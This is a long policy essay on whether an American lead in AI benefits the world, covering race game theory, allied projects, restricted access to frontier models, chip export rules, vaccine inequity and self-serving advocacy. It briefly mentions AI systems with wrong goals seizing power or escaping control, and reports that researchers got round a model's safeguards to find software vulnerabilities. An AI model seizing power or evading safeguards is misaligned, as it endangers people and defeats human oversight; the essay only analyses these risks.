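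The objection weakens the self-interested case for an American lead more than the moral case. If the Chinese government threatened only its own citizens, Americans would have little to fear from it. But Chinese citizens are about a sixth of humanity, and their suffering counts fully in the engineer's argument. She needs to show that an American lead would protect them.

An American lead might not protect people in China for long. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China gets AI comparable to the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. The Chinese government could then use it to automate its repression, a year or two later than it otherwise would have. To prevent this permanently, the United States would have to keep powerful AI out of China or change how China's government behaves, and a two-year lead does neither by itself.

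### How racing could defeat its purpose

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the contest itself raises the risk of catastrophe so much that even the likely winner should avoid competing. The comparison so far has not accounted for this effect.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of 100 million deaths. AI systems with the wrong goals could seize power, or a person or group in control of AGI could misuse it. A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI. A series of rapid disruptions could overwhelm societies until they collapsed. Or people could hand over more and more decisions to AI, each for good reasons, until nobody was in control. Supporters of racing usually hope that technical research will make AI do what its developers intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that this would remove only the danger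 of systems with the wrong goals. The other dangers, they note, also need political and social responses, such as laws and treaties, and these take time.

Racing would probably set back the technical research too. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities would also lose much of their value if competition kept developers from stopping after they learned that a model was unsafe.

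The risk of war comes partly from uncertainty. Governments can count missiles, but they find it hard to judge how good another country's AI is, so both sides could think they would win. They might also fear that AI would soon locate their nuclear submarines and leave them unable to retaliate. Even if mistaken, that fear could make them quicker to attack in a crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that a country would start a war over AI alone. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power is extremely dangerous. But the United States and China might fight over Taiwan anyway, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

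Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the prisoner's dilemma scores to account for this. They give each country 1 instead of 2 when both race, because of the added risks, and 3 instead of 4 when it races alone, because it might not gain a decisive strategic advantage. A country whose rival holds back now scores 3 whether it races or not, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

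This is a weaker result than it sounds. If the rival does race, a country still scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so on these scores racing is sometimes better and never worse. Their case for restraint really depends on a further claim, that a country which races makes its rival more likely to do the same. Suppose the rival has a 40% chance of racing if a country holds back and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Then the country can expect 1.8 from restraint and 1.4 from racing. If the chances are 50% and 70%, it can expect 1.5 and 1.6, and racing is slightly better. (The two philosophers intend only the order of the scores to matter, so these figures are just an illustration.)

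It therefore matters whether China is already racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little sign of it in the Chinese government's public statements or actions, and warns that American talk of a race could provoke one. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a Chinese strategy of spreading AI through the whole economy and improving it through use, instead of relying on a single breakthrough. The Commission leaves open whether China prefers this approach or has adopted it because it cannot get enough chips. Chinese laboratories do want AGI, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that by AGI they mean something "smart enough to do human work".

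China is clearly competing hard. Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors, and the head of Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. It is much less clear whether China would hold back on the most dangerous systems if the United States did, and the case against racing is strongest if that is still undecided.

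### Would a large lead ease the race?

In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States give up some of its advantage for safety by slowing down at the critical moment. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. On this view, a close race is dangerous, so the United States should get further ahead.

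*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to test the idea. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each decide whether to race to superintelligence or to pause and make it safe. Pausing removes all risk, but a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*, and loss of control harms both countries by *C*, which can be greater than 1.

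Racing also makes a country likelier to win. In one version of the model, which assumes that the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and that there is little uncertainty about the technology, racing against a country that has paused multiplies the odds of winning by about 4.5. If its rival pauses, a country will pause too as long as

*C* ≥ 5.18 × *P* − 1,

where *P* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice.

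When the countries are evenly matched, *P* is 50% for both, and each will keep to a joint pause if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the frontrunner's chance of winning rises to 88%, it will readily join a pause because it expects to win anyway. But the laggard will pause only if losing control is at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. It has so little chance of winning a safe contest that it has more to gain by cutting corners on safety.

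Here too, whether a large lead lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on the baseline. Suppose losing control is twice as bad as winning is good. If evenly matched countries both race, the risk is 15%. With a large lead, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The laggard then has about a 38% chance of winning, and the risk is about 6%, well below that of a race between equals. But if evenly matched countries trusted each other, they could keep to a joint pause, and there would be no risk. A large lead rules this out, because the laggard would break the agreement.

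Roussel and colleagues call the situation with a careful leader and a reckless follower "Subversion". Their model has only two countries, each of which chooses once, and it ends when one wins, although in reality the loser could go on to build an unsafe system of its own. Still, the model shows that Aschenbrenner's reply is incomplete, because he considers how a lead would affect the United States but says too little about how it would affect China.

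Experimental evidence also supports this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Neither raising the maximum risk from 0.6 to 0.9 nor players' general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe option. Their choices depended on their position in the race and what their opponent did. Once one player acted unsafely, the other became more likely to do so, because staying safe meant falling behind. The players were not governments and did not face the risk of losing a war, so the results may not apply to races between countries.

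Secrecy makes restraint harder still. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models developers whose newest systems stay hidden until release. The longer a system stays hidden, the bigger the lead its developer can build before a rival notices and responds, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites earlier work showing that an industry puts more of its resources into speed when it splits into more firms, which gives some support for having fewer competitors. It also cites a finding that a bigger prize for arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe, which is a problem for anyone who seeks a lead on the grounds that it would be decisive.

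The United States does not have as large a lead as Aschenbrenner's argument requires. Anthropic wants a lead of at least a year, but in April 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro only about eight months behind the best models. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, roughly matched an American model from six months earlier, and in cyberattacks it roughly matched one from only four months earlier. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as matching much newer American models in the ability to carry out tasks on its own, though it scored well below them on CAISI's own software tests.

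A longer lead would be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies cannot yet stop a determined government from stealing their models, so a rival might catch up by copying them. If the lead became large enough to threaten China's independence, the Chinese government would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack American data centres. Aschenbrenner has to assume that China would tolerate such a lead and that the American government would use it to make AI safe, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* casts doubt on both assumptions.

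### A project shared with allies

A shared project might offer some of the advantages of a lead with less of the danger. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how the United States could develop the most advanced AI with its democratic allies and private companies. The allies would bring things the United States lacks. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have companies essential to making advanced chips, and Britain and Canada have skilled researchers.

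Belfield thinks an AI project funded jointly by the United States and its allies would be safer than a purely American one, partly because it would be harder to keep secret. The American officials who ran the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress and even from the vice president, and nobody outside could question their decisions. Allies who were paying for the AI project would expect to know what it was doing, and could leave if they disagreed. China would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack, since the American president would have to hide the plan from several other governments or persuade them to take part. The project could share some of its safety assessments with China to show that it was not preparing an attack.

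A joint project would have drawbacks. If every member had a veto, the project might never decide anything, so Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions and take the largest share of the benefits. More members would also mean more opportunities for spies. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union some of the Manhattan Project's most important secrets, was a British citizen. The strict security needed to prevent spying could drive away researchers and slow the work.

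Belfield's project would also still give the allies a lead over China. It would have most of the world's advanced chips, and if it gained a decisive advantage, the Chinese government would have much the same reason to fear it as to fear an American project. He hopes it would eventually make agreements with adversaries, but only in the last of five stages, after the allies have absorbed the remaining national and private projects. An engineer who assigns a shared project a value of 80 in the example needs to decide whether she means this project or one that includes China from the start, which would do more to end the race but would be much harder to arrange.

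If she means the allied project, her reason for refusing to work abroad becomes rather weak, because British and Canadian researchers would be among its main contributors and she could help build it from London or Toronto.

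## Whether the benefits reach people in other countries

An American lead could be better for the world in total even if most of its benefits stayed in the United States. But Americans are only about 4% of humanity, so an impartial defence of the lead depends mostly on how it affects everyone else. Telling a farmer in Malawi that the total is higher won't persuade him if he gets none of the benefits.

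### Benefits that spread and benefits the leader must share

Some benefits spread without the leading country deciding to share them. If AI helps American researchers wipe out a disease, people in Malawi stop catching it too. Scientists anywhere can use a published discovery, and when competition lowers the price of a product, foreign customers usually pay less. Other benefits reach outsiders only if the leading country or its companies allow it. These include advanced chips, access to the strongest models, a share of the revenue and a say in the rules. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) makes a similar distinction between resources that spread passively through markets and those distributed deliberately.

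People in other countries can benefit from a technology even if they can't use it themselves. After the makers of the Firefox browser got access to Claude Mythos Preview, they fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. Very few organisations could use the model, but everyone who used Firefox got a safer browser, including people in China.

However, knowledge spreads only if its owners share it. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The forceps could save mothers and babies in difficult births, but the family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect its business. Other doctors adopted the instrument only after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, had invented something similar and published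 the details in 1723. By contrast, after Volvo's engineer Nils Bohlin designed the modern seat belt in 1959, the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free, and the design spread quickly around the world.

The convergence argument is safest when it relies on benefits that spread to other countries, because it then needs no prediction about how generous the American government will be. But these benefits also give the least reason for the United States in particular to lead. A cure discovered in Toronto or Shanghai would spread in much the same way, so the engineer can count it in favour of an American lead only if she shows that the lead would bring it sooner. Access to chips and frontier models depends heavily on which country controls them, so for those benefits she needs evidence about how that country uses its control.

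Protection from a hostile superpower is an unusual benefit because it spreads to other countries and also depends on which country leads. If an American lead stopped the Chinese government from dominating other countries, Kenyans would be safer even if no one sold them chips, though they would still have to trust the United States not to dominate them.

### Ordinary models

Kratsios pointed out in New Delhi that most users of the leading American AI platforms already live outside the United States. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude by early 2025. No government had to arrange this, because software crosses borders more easily than machinery and companies want customers.

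The price of using a model has also fallen quickly, even as the best models have become more expensive to train. Dennis and colleagues attribute the fall to greater efficiency and competition, and warn that prices may stop falling if the market becomes less competitive. This is a problem for supporters of a very large national lead, because American companies would still compete with one another but would have less reason to cut prices if cheap Chinese models disappeared from the market.

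The same price takes a larger share of people's income in poorer countries. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription, which was required for OpenAI's o1 model, cost $20 a month everywhere. In the poorest countries, where the average income is $1,145 a year or less, that is at least a fifth of that income. Free versions existed but limited use. Netflix and Microsoft charge less in some countries, but no leading AI developer did so at the time. AI companies may have been reluctant because some were already losing money and because customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price.

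Cheaper subscriptions would not help the two billion people who have no internet access. Many others lack reliable electricity or a suitable device. The market spreads AI to other countries, but people with money and infrastructure get it first, and some economists expect this to widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

### Who got Mythos

The strongest models have been much less available abroad. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including technology companies, banks and American government agencies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that British financial institutions would be next. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that the company was extending access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

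The company did not name the countries, but Business Today (2026) repeats a list from the Financial Times: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only one that is not rich, and none are in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. The new users included Samsung, NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

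More people benefit than this list suggests. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. A hospital in Ghana may be safer because a supplier in Germany has repaired its code. But the hospital cannot use the model to check software it wrote itself.

Ten days after the expansion, access became much narrower. Anthropic had just released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected defenders. On June 12 the US government ordered the company to keep both from foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

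Some organisations kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, names the American companies Dragos and Cisco among them and reports that ENISA lost its access. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). The government lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Foreign partners had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

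The government issued the order after researchers at Amazon got round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order cut foreigners off from Fable 5 over something they could have done with a Chinese model.

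A government may have good reason to restrict a model like Mythos, because it can be used to attack software as well as defend it. Releasing it to everyone would put people everywhere at risk, including those in poor countries. But restriction also puts the organisations left out at a disadvantage. In early June Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would need the most advanced tools to defend themselves. Those still waiting for access when attackers get such models will have had no chance to prepare.

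Access to advanced models remains selective. Anthropic offers the current version of Claude Mythos to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). The American government has set up what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system for advanced models. As of October it had not published the framework, so other governments could not read it, and they had no vote on it. It was also unclear whether companies could still share their models with those governments.

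### Who can buy chips

A country that could buy enough advanced chips would depend less on American companies for access to models. On November 19, 2026, a new American rule made buying them harder for several countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to three groups of countries defined by US export law, one of which is countries under American arms embargoes, such as China. The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because American officials fear that buyers there will pass chips on. It also requires licences for chips used in data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

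The rule exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States in the five added countries. An American company can therefore equip a data centre near Jakarta without the licence that an Indonesian company would need. Indonesians may still be able to rent computing power from the American company, but they will not control the chips.

Exporters can apply for licences, so the rule is not a ban. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says that the government remains committed to promoting "the global adoption of American technology". That commitment is consistent with the rule if adoption means using American AI, but harder to reconcile with it if adoption includes owning the means to build one's own AI. Brazilians and Indonesians bear part of the burden of keeping chips from China, whatever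 they think of the policy.

### What downloadable Chinese models offer

Chinese laboratories have often released their models' weights, the files needed to run a copy. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer has published the weights, it can no longer control who uses them. This gives users abroad a kind of security. In June 2026, a company in Nairobi that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it overnight, while a company running a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers was unaffected.

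Developers can also adapt a downloaded model to local languages and needs without asking permission. The Indian government has made applications built on open models a core part of its national AI programme. The weights are free, but running them costs money, and a country with few chips and frequent power cuts will get much less out of a free model than South Korea will. Criminals also keep their access, because no one can take back a model they have downloaded.

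Chinese laboratories have given outsiders the weights of their models, which the leading American ones mostly withhold, although Meta has published those of its Llama models. An engineer in Shenzhen could fairly cite this in an argument for a Chinese lead. But Chinese laboratories may be releasing weights in large part because they are behind. A company without the best model can win users by giving away a slightly worse one, and it loses that incentive if it takes the lead. Anthropic, which competes with these laboratories, reports that they already seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. It also says that businesses have been slower to adopt open Chinese models than closed ones from leading laboratories.

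### Covid-19 vaccines as a test

When a few rich countries lead in a technology that everyone needs, people in poorer countries can wait longer for it, as they did for Covid-19 vaccines. The first vaccines arrived in December 2020. By April 2021, people had received more than 700 million doses, over 87% of them in richer countries and 0.2% in low-income ones, according to UN News (2021). *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity* reports that by the end of that year, high-income countries had vaccinated 75–80% of their people and low-income countries less than 10%.

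Rich countries had promised to help supply poorer ones with COVID-19 vaccines. COVAX, the international scheme for doing this, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but *COVID-19 Vaccine Boosters* puts its shipments by October at 311 million. The United States had pledged to deliver at least 1.1 billion doses before 2023 and had shipped 200 million by late October 2021. By then, some rich countries were already considering boosters for their own populations.

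Even so, the science helped people almost everywhere. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, used a model of 185 countries and territories, leaving out China, to estimate how many more people would have died without vaccines. They put the number of deaths averted in the first year at 19.8 million:

| Countries | Deaths averted | Per 10,000 people |
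|---|---|---|
| High-income | 8.0 million | 66 |
| Upper-middle-income | 4.2 million | 37 |
| Lower-middle-income | 7.4 million | 22 |
| Low-income | 0.18 million | 3 |

About 60% of the people saved lived outside high-income countries, which is the best evidence here for the convergence argument. This is partly because vaccine makers shared some of their know-how abroad. India, for example, made hundreds of millions of doses of a vaccine developed in Oxford. The poorest countries gained least because they could not make vaccines and had little money to buy them. Their populations are also younger, so fewer people there would have died without vaccines. The estimate assumes that people would have taken no extra precautions without vaccines, which probably exaggerates the benefit in rich countries that lifted their restrictions.

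In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) estimated that about 1.3 million fewer people would have died by the end of 2021 if the world had divided the same vaccine supply so that each country could vaccinate an equal proportion of its adults. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries but risen by 22% in high-income ones. Fairer sharing would therefore have reduced deaths worldwide but increased them in the countries that had the vaccines, unless those countries had protected themselves in other ways.

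Moore and colleagues found that if rich countries had shared their vaccine doses and lifted restrictions more slowly, deaths worldwide over the first two years of the pandemic would have been 84 per 100,000 people instead of 133. Fewer infections would also have made dangerous new variants less likely to emerge. The researchers conclude that sharing according to need benefits everyone, but this holds only if people in rich countries accept longer restrictions, and they call the effect on behaviour highly speculative.

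Other studies estimate how many deaths more or earlier doses would have prevented, whoever supplied them. Watson and colleagues calculate that another 599,300 people would have survived if every country had fully vaccinated 40% of its eligible population by the end of 2021, the World Health Organization's target. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* models 20 lower-income countries and suggests that more than half of the deaths there in the early months of vaccination could have been avoided if those countries had vaccinated as fast as selected rich countries. Starting as early as the rich countries did, with no additional doses, would have prevented between 6% and 50% of deaths, depending on the country.

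Whether the rich world's lead in vaccines was good for outsiders therefore depends on the baseline. It saved millions of them compared with having no vaccines, but many died who would have lived if the same doses had been divided fairly. An engineer who cites vaccines as an example of national success helping everyone is right about the science, but the early doses went mostly to the people who were already ahead.

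AI could in some ways be easier to share than vaccines. Each dose can go to only one person, while the same model can serve people in both Ohio and Lagos if there are enough chips to run it. Sharing a model also doesn't directly cause deaths at home, as giving away doses early in 2021 could have done. But AI could be used to attack a power grid, and a government that sees it as a weapon has a reason to withhold it that no government had with vaccines. The orders of June and November 2026 were both based on national security.

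### Proposals for sharing the gains

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that outsiders should not have to rely on the leader's goodwill. They claim that advanced technology belongs to the world, in the sense that everyone is entitled to "benefit materially" from it. An opportunity to benefit is not enough, so a country could not meet this claim by putting a model online if people lacked the electricity to use it. Their five arguments appeal to human rights, the good that technology could do, the luck of where a person is born, the many people who have contributed to human knowledge, and the injustice of the world economy.

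Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't think any one of these arguments is decisive. The argument from human rights, for instance, is strong where people lack food or medicine, but no longer applies once they have enough, and it leaves open whether governments or technology companies must pay. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect that spreading the benefits of AI will take a mixture of methods, including open publication, free products, public services and international action, but they leave the details to later work.

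Dennis and colleagues supply many of the missing details. Countries and companies could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money made from AI. The table shows who would pay under some of the schemes they discuss.

| Scheme | Who would pay | Who would receive | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies whose profits pass a very high threshold | People worldwide, through a trust or aid organisation | OpenAI had a similar cap on investors' returns, but by early 2025 reportedly planned to drop it |
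| Foreign aid from taxes on AI profits | Governments of leading AI countries | Poorer countries | In 2023 only 5 of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target for aid |
| Global fund | Leading governments and AI companies | Poorer countries, through grants or dividends | Similar funds exist for vaccines, AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria |
| Subsidised exports | The exporting country's government | Buyers in poorer countries | The US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million for AI between January 2020 and September 2023 |

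Cash would be the most useful to many recipients, because they could spend it on AI or on something they needed more. It is also the hardest to get, because shareholders would object to giving away profits and voters tend to object to larger aid budgets. The Windfall Clause is meant to avoid this problem by having companies commit to giving before they have made the money, when they give up little by promising.

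Belfield proposes sharing chips instead, with conditions. An international agency would spread the benefits of AI and monitor safety, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. Under a companion agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Access to the chips would give countries a reason to cooperate on safety, and a poor country with good regulation would have a better claim to the chips than a rich country without it.

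As far as the public record shows, neither the United States nor China has accepted a duty to share AI's proceeds with other countries. Both offer help of their own choosing. In 2023 the United States joined Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and African partners in an £80 million programme for AI in Africa, and it has since promised the export financing and volunteers that Kratsios announced in New Delhi. China has set up its cooperation organisation in Shanghai. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) warns that billions of people could miss out if AI development continues on its current course.

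People can gain a great deal from another country's help even when that country mainly wants customers and allies. But Dennis and colleagues point out that a powerful country can use such help to pressure weaker ones to adopt policies they would otherwise reject, and a country that runs its hospitals on another country's AI would find it hard to refuse.

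## How to tell whether the claim is self-serving

The engineer's employer and her government both gain if people believe that an American lead is best for the world. She may believe it because of the evidence, or because it lets her keep a job she already wanted and feel good about it. She can't tell which by looking inward, since a biased belief usually feels the same as a sound one.

### The opera and human welfare

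In his essay *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis imagines Oliver telling Eleanor that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver says that donating to the opera is best for that too. Lewis thinks Eleanor should be suspicious, because Oliver probably loved the opera first and looked for the welfare argument afterwards.

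The suspicion has a statistical basis. A chart could show every possible donation as a dot, with its benefit to the arts on one axis and its benefit to human welfare on the other. If the two benefits were unrelated, the best of 1,000 donations for the arts would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of also being the best for welfare. If they matched perfectly, the dots would form a straight line and the same donation would be best for both.

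Most pairs of aims lie between these extremes. The dots form an ellipse, so a donation that does well on one aim tends to do well on the other, but the best donation for one is usually not the best for the other. One reason is that many options are almost as good as the best one, and one of them will probably do better on the other aim by chance. A fast serve helps in tennis, for instance, but the fastest servers are not the best players. The other reason is that people who pursue one aim as far as they can often sacrifice the other. Fit people tend to be good at both running and throwing, but elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other.

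"Best for my country" and "best for the world" are related in much the same way. The table gives made-up scores for five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Value to Americans | Value to the world |
|---|---|---|
| American lead, benefits mostly kept at home | 90 | 60 |
| American lead, chips and models widely shared | 80 | 75 |
| Project shared with allies | 75 | 80 |
| Slower development agreed with China | 60 | 85 |
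| Chinese lead | 20 | 20 |

The two columns are highly correlated (about 0.73), mainly because a Chinese lead scores badly on both. But the other four outcomes rank in exactly the opposite order for Americans and for the world.

If we delete the three middle rows, an American lead becomes best for everyone. Lewis accepts that a convergence can arise without bias when there are few options. If Oliver could only donate to the opera or punch people in the face, it would be no surprise that donating to the opera was better on both counts. So the engineer's conclusion is unsurprising if the only options are an American lead and a Chinese one. If there are others, she may have found a convergence only because she left them out.

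Lewis also allows that two aims may be very closely related. For example, the best runner over 100 metres may well be the best over 200. American and global interests are about that closely related in preventing an AI catastrophe, but not in bargaining over trade. Convergence is also more likely when a few options are far better than the rest, because fewer options are then close enough to the best one to beat it on the second aim.

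It would be unremarkable if an American lead were good for Americans and fairly good for other people. The engineer's argument depends on the stronger claim that an American lead is best, which needs more explanation.

Lewis suggests that people check whether a change of mind has changed anything else. Suppose the engineer joined her laboratory at 22 because she wanted America to win, and at 30 came to believe that everyone's interests count equally. A change that large should probably alter some of her views about export controls, foreign access to models or the job in Toronto. If she keeps all of those views and only replaces the reasons, she should suspect that she adopted the new reasons to protect her old conclusions.

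She should also notice when she stops examining the options. Lewis finds that people often point to some benefit of their favourite option, call the alternatives speculative, and stop there. An agreement with China is speculative, but so is the prediction that an American government would use a two-year lead wisely.

### Carr and the harmony of interests

The British historian and former diplomat E. H. Carr made a similar charge against whole countries in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). He attacked what he called the doctrine of the harmony of interests, the belief that nations' interests naturally fit together, so that a powerful country serves the world by serving itself.

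Free trade was one of his main examples. In the nineteenth century, Richard Cobden and other British liberals extended Adam Smith's economics to relations between countries. They expected free trade to make every nation richer and to bring peace by tying nations together. Yamanaka writes in *Rethinking Nineteenth-century Liberal Internationalism in Context* that British industry was ahead of its rivals and gained most from open markets, so the British tended to see free trade as a universal good. Countries without the industry to compete gained much less.

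Powerful countries can take the same view of weapons. Schwarz (2015), in *E.H. Carr and the Realities of World Politics*, notes that international agreements treated dominant powers' battleships as defensive and weaker powers' submarines as offensive. Carr also quoted President Woodrow Wilson, who said that the United States was "founded for the benefit of humanity" and that its principles were the principles of mankind.

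Carr thought that supposedly universal principles were "unconscious reflexions of national policy", a phrase that the political scientist Peter Wilson (2009) quotes in *E.H. Carr's The Twenty Years' Crisis*. Carr had sincere people in mind, so if he was right, the engineer's sincerity does little to support her claim.

A claim can be useful to the person who makes it and still be true. Free trade may have helped many countries besides Britain, and economists can investigate that by studying prices and wages without asking what Cobden wanted. Schwarz argues against Carr that exposing the interests behind a policy does not show that the policy is unwise. Peter Wilson reads Carr as saying that people should look for the interests behind appeals to peace or law, not that such appeals are always invalid. Lewis likewise accepts that Oliver could be both biased and right.

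Carr's own record is a warning to people who enjoy exposing other people's motives. He judged Western leaders so harshly, and gave Hitler so much benefit of the doubt, that he recommended appeasing Germany. He could see how Britain's principles served Britain, but he still misjudged Germany's intentions. Someone who sees how American claims about AI serve America could still trust Chinese claims too much.

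### What an interested speaker's word is worth

We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how far a speaker with a stake in a claim should change our minds. Suppose we start with a 40% chance that an American lead would be best for the world, and an executive at an American AI company then says it would. There is a 95% chance he would say this if it were true and an 80% chance if it were false, because he has strong reasons to believe it either way. His statement should therefore raise our estimate only to about 44%.

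In 1,000 such cases, the claim would be true in 400, and the executive would assert it in 380 of them. It would be false in 600, and he would assert it in 480 of those. So he would be right in 380 of the 860 cases where he made the claim, or 44%. His assertion raises the probability that the claim is true by only four percentage points, from 40% to 44%.

Suppose someone with nothing at stake would assert the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. If 400 of 1,000 such claims were true, she would assert 440 of them and be right about 320, so her assertion would raise the probability from 40% to 73%.

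| Speaker | Asserts it if true | Asserts it if false | Probability after "yes" | Probability after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested advocate | 95% | 80% | 44% | 14% |
| Disinterested assessor | 80% | 20% | 73% | 14% |

The ratio between the first two percentages is what matters. The assessor is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false, but the advocate is only about 1.2 times as likely. It would take about eight advocates, each deciding independently, to provide as much evidence as one assessor. In practice, advocates don't decide independently, because they have similar incentives and talk to one another. A letter signed by a hundred executives may therefore provide little more evidence than a statement from one of them.

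If the speaker rejects the claim, the probability falls to 14% in both cases, as the last column shows. When an advocate speaks against his own interest, his statement is as informative as the same statement from a neutral expert.

These figures apply only to claims that rest on the speaker's word. If the executive offers evidence others can check, such as a count of the Chinese laboratories that publish safety results, they can judge it without trusting him. They still need to ask what he has left out, because an advocate could quote DeepSeek's poor safety results from 2025 and never mention that some newer Chinese models have done better.

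### Who gains from the story of an AI race

American AI companies have used rivalry with China to argue for policies that would benefit them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines their March 2025 responses to the American government's request for advice on its AI plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and said that state AI laws could weaken American competitiveness and national security. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic supported strengthening American dominance and asked the government to remove barriers to deploying AI quickly.

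This kind of argument is older than the current contest over AI. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Talk of a race can also help companies raise money, since a prediction that worries governments can attract investors. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that such talk justifies aggressive investment and lets private companies shape policy to entrench their own control. Its example is Stargate, a $500 billion American infrastructure project. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

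Senators sometimes repeat companies' claims without the caveats. At the first of the hearings Leach studied, Sam Altman said OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Most witnesses came from the technology industry, so senators had fewer chances to hear such claims from people who would not profit from them.

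William Dally of Nvidia, which sells AI chips around the world, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, wants tighter limits on chip sales. Each company's view suits its business, but that doesn't show which of them is right.

The companies reply that the danger is real and that they have a duty to warn people. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to American security within two to three years, and that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries who did not share American values. The companies can also point to requests for more government oversight. Anthropic asked the government to become able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, and Amodei now wants it to have the power to block dangerous releases. A cynic could answer that a large company can survive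 strict testing more easily than a small one. Still, these requests could cost Anthropic a lot, so they deserve more weight than a request for lighter rules.

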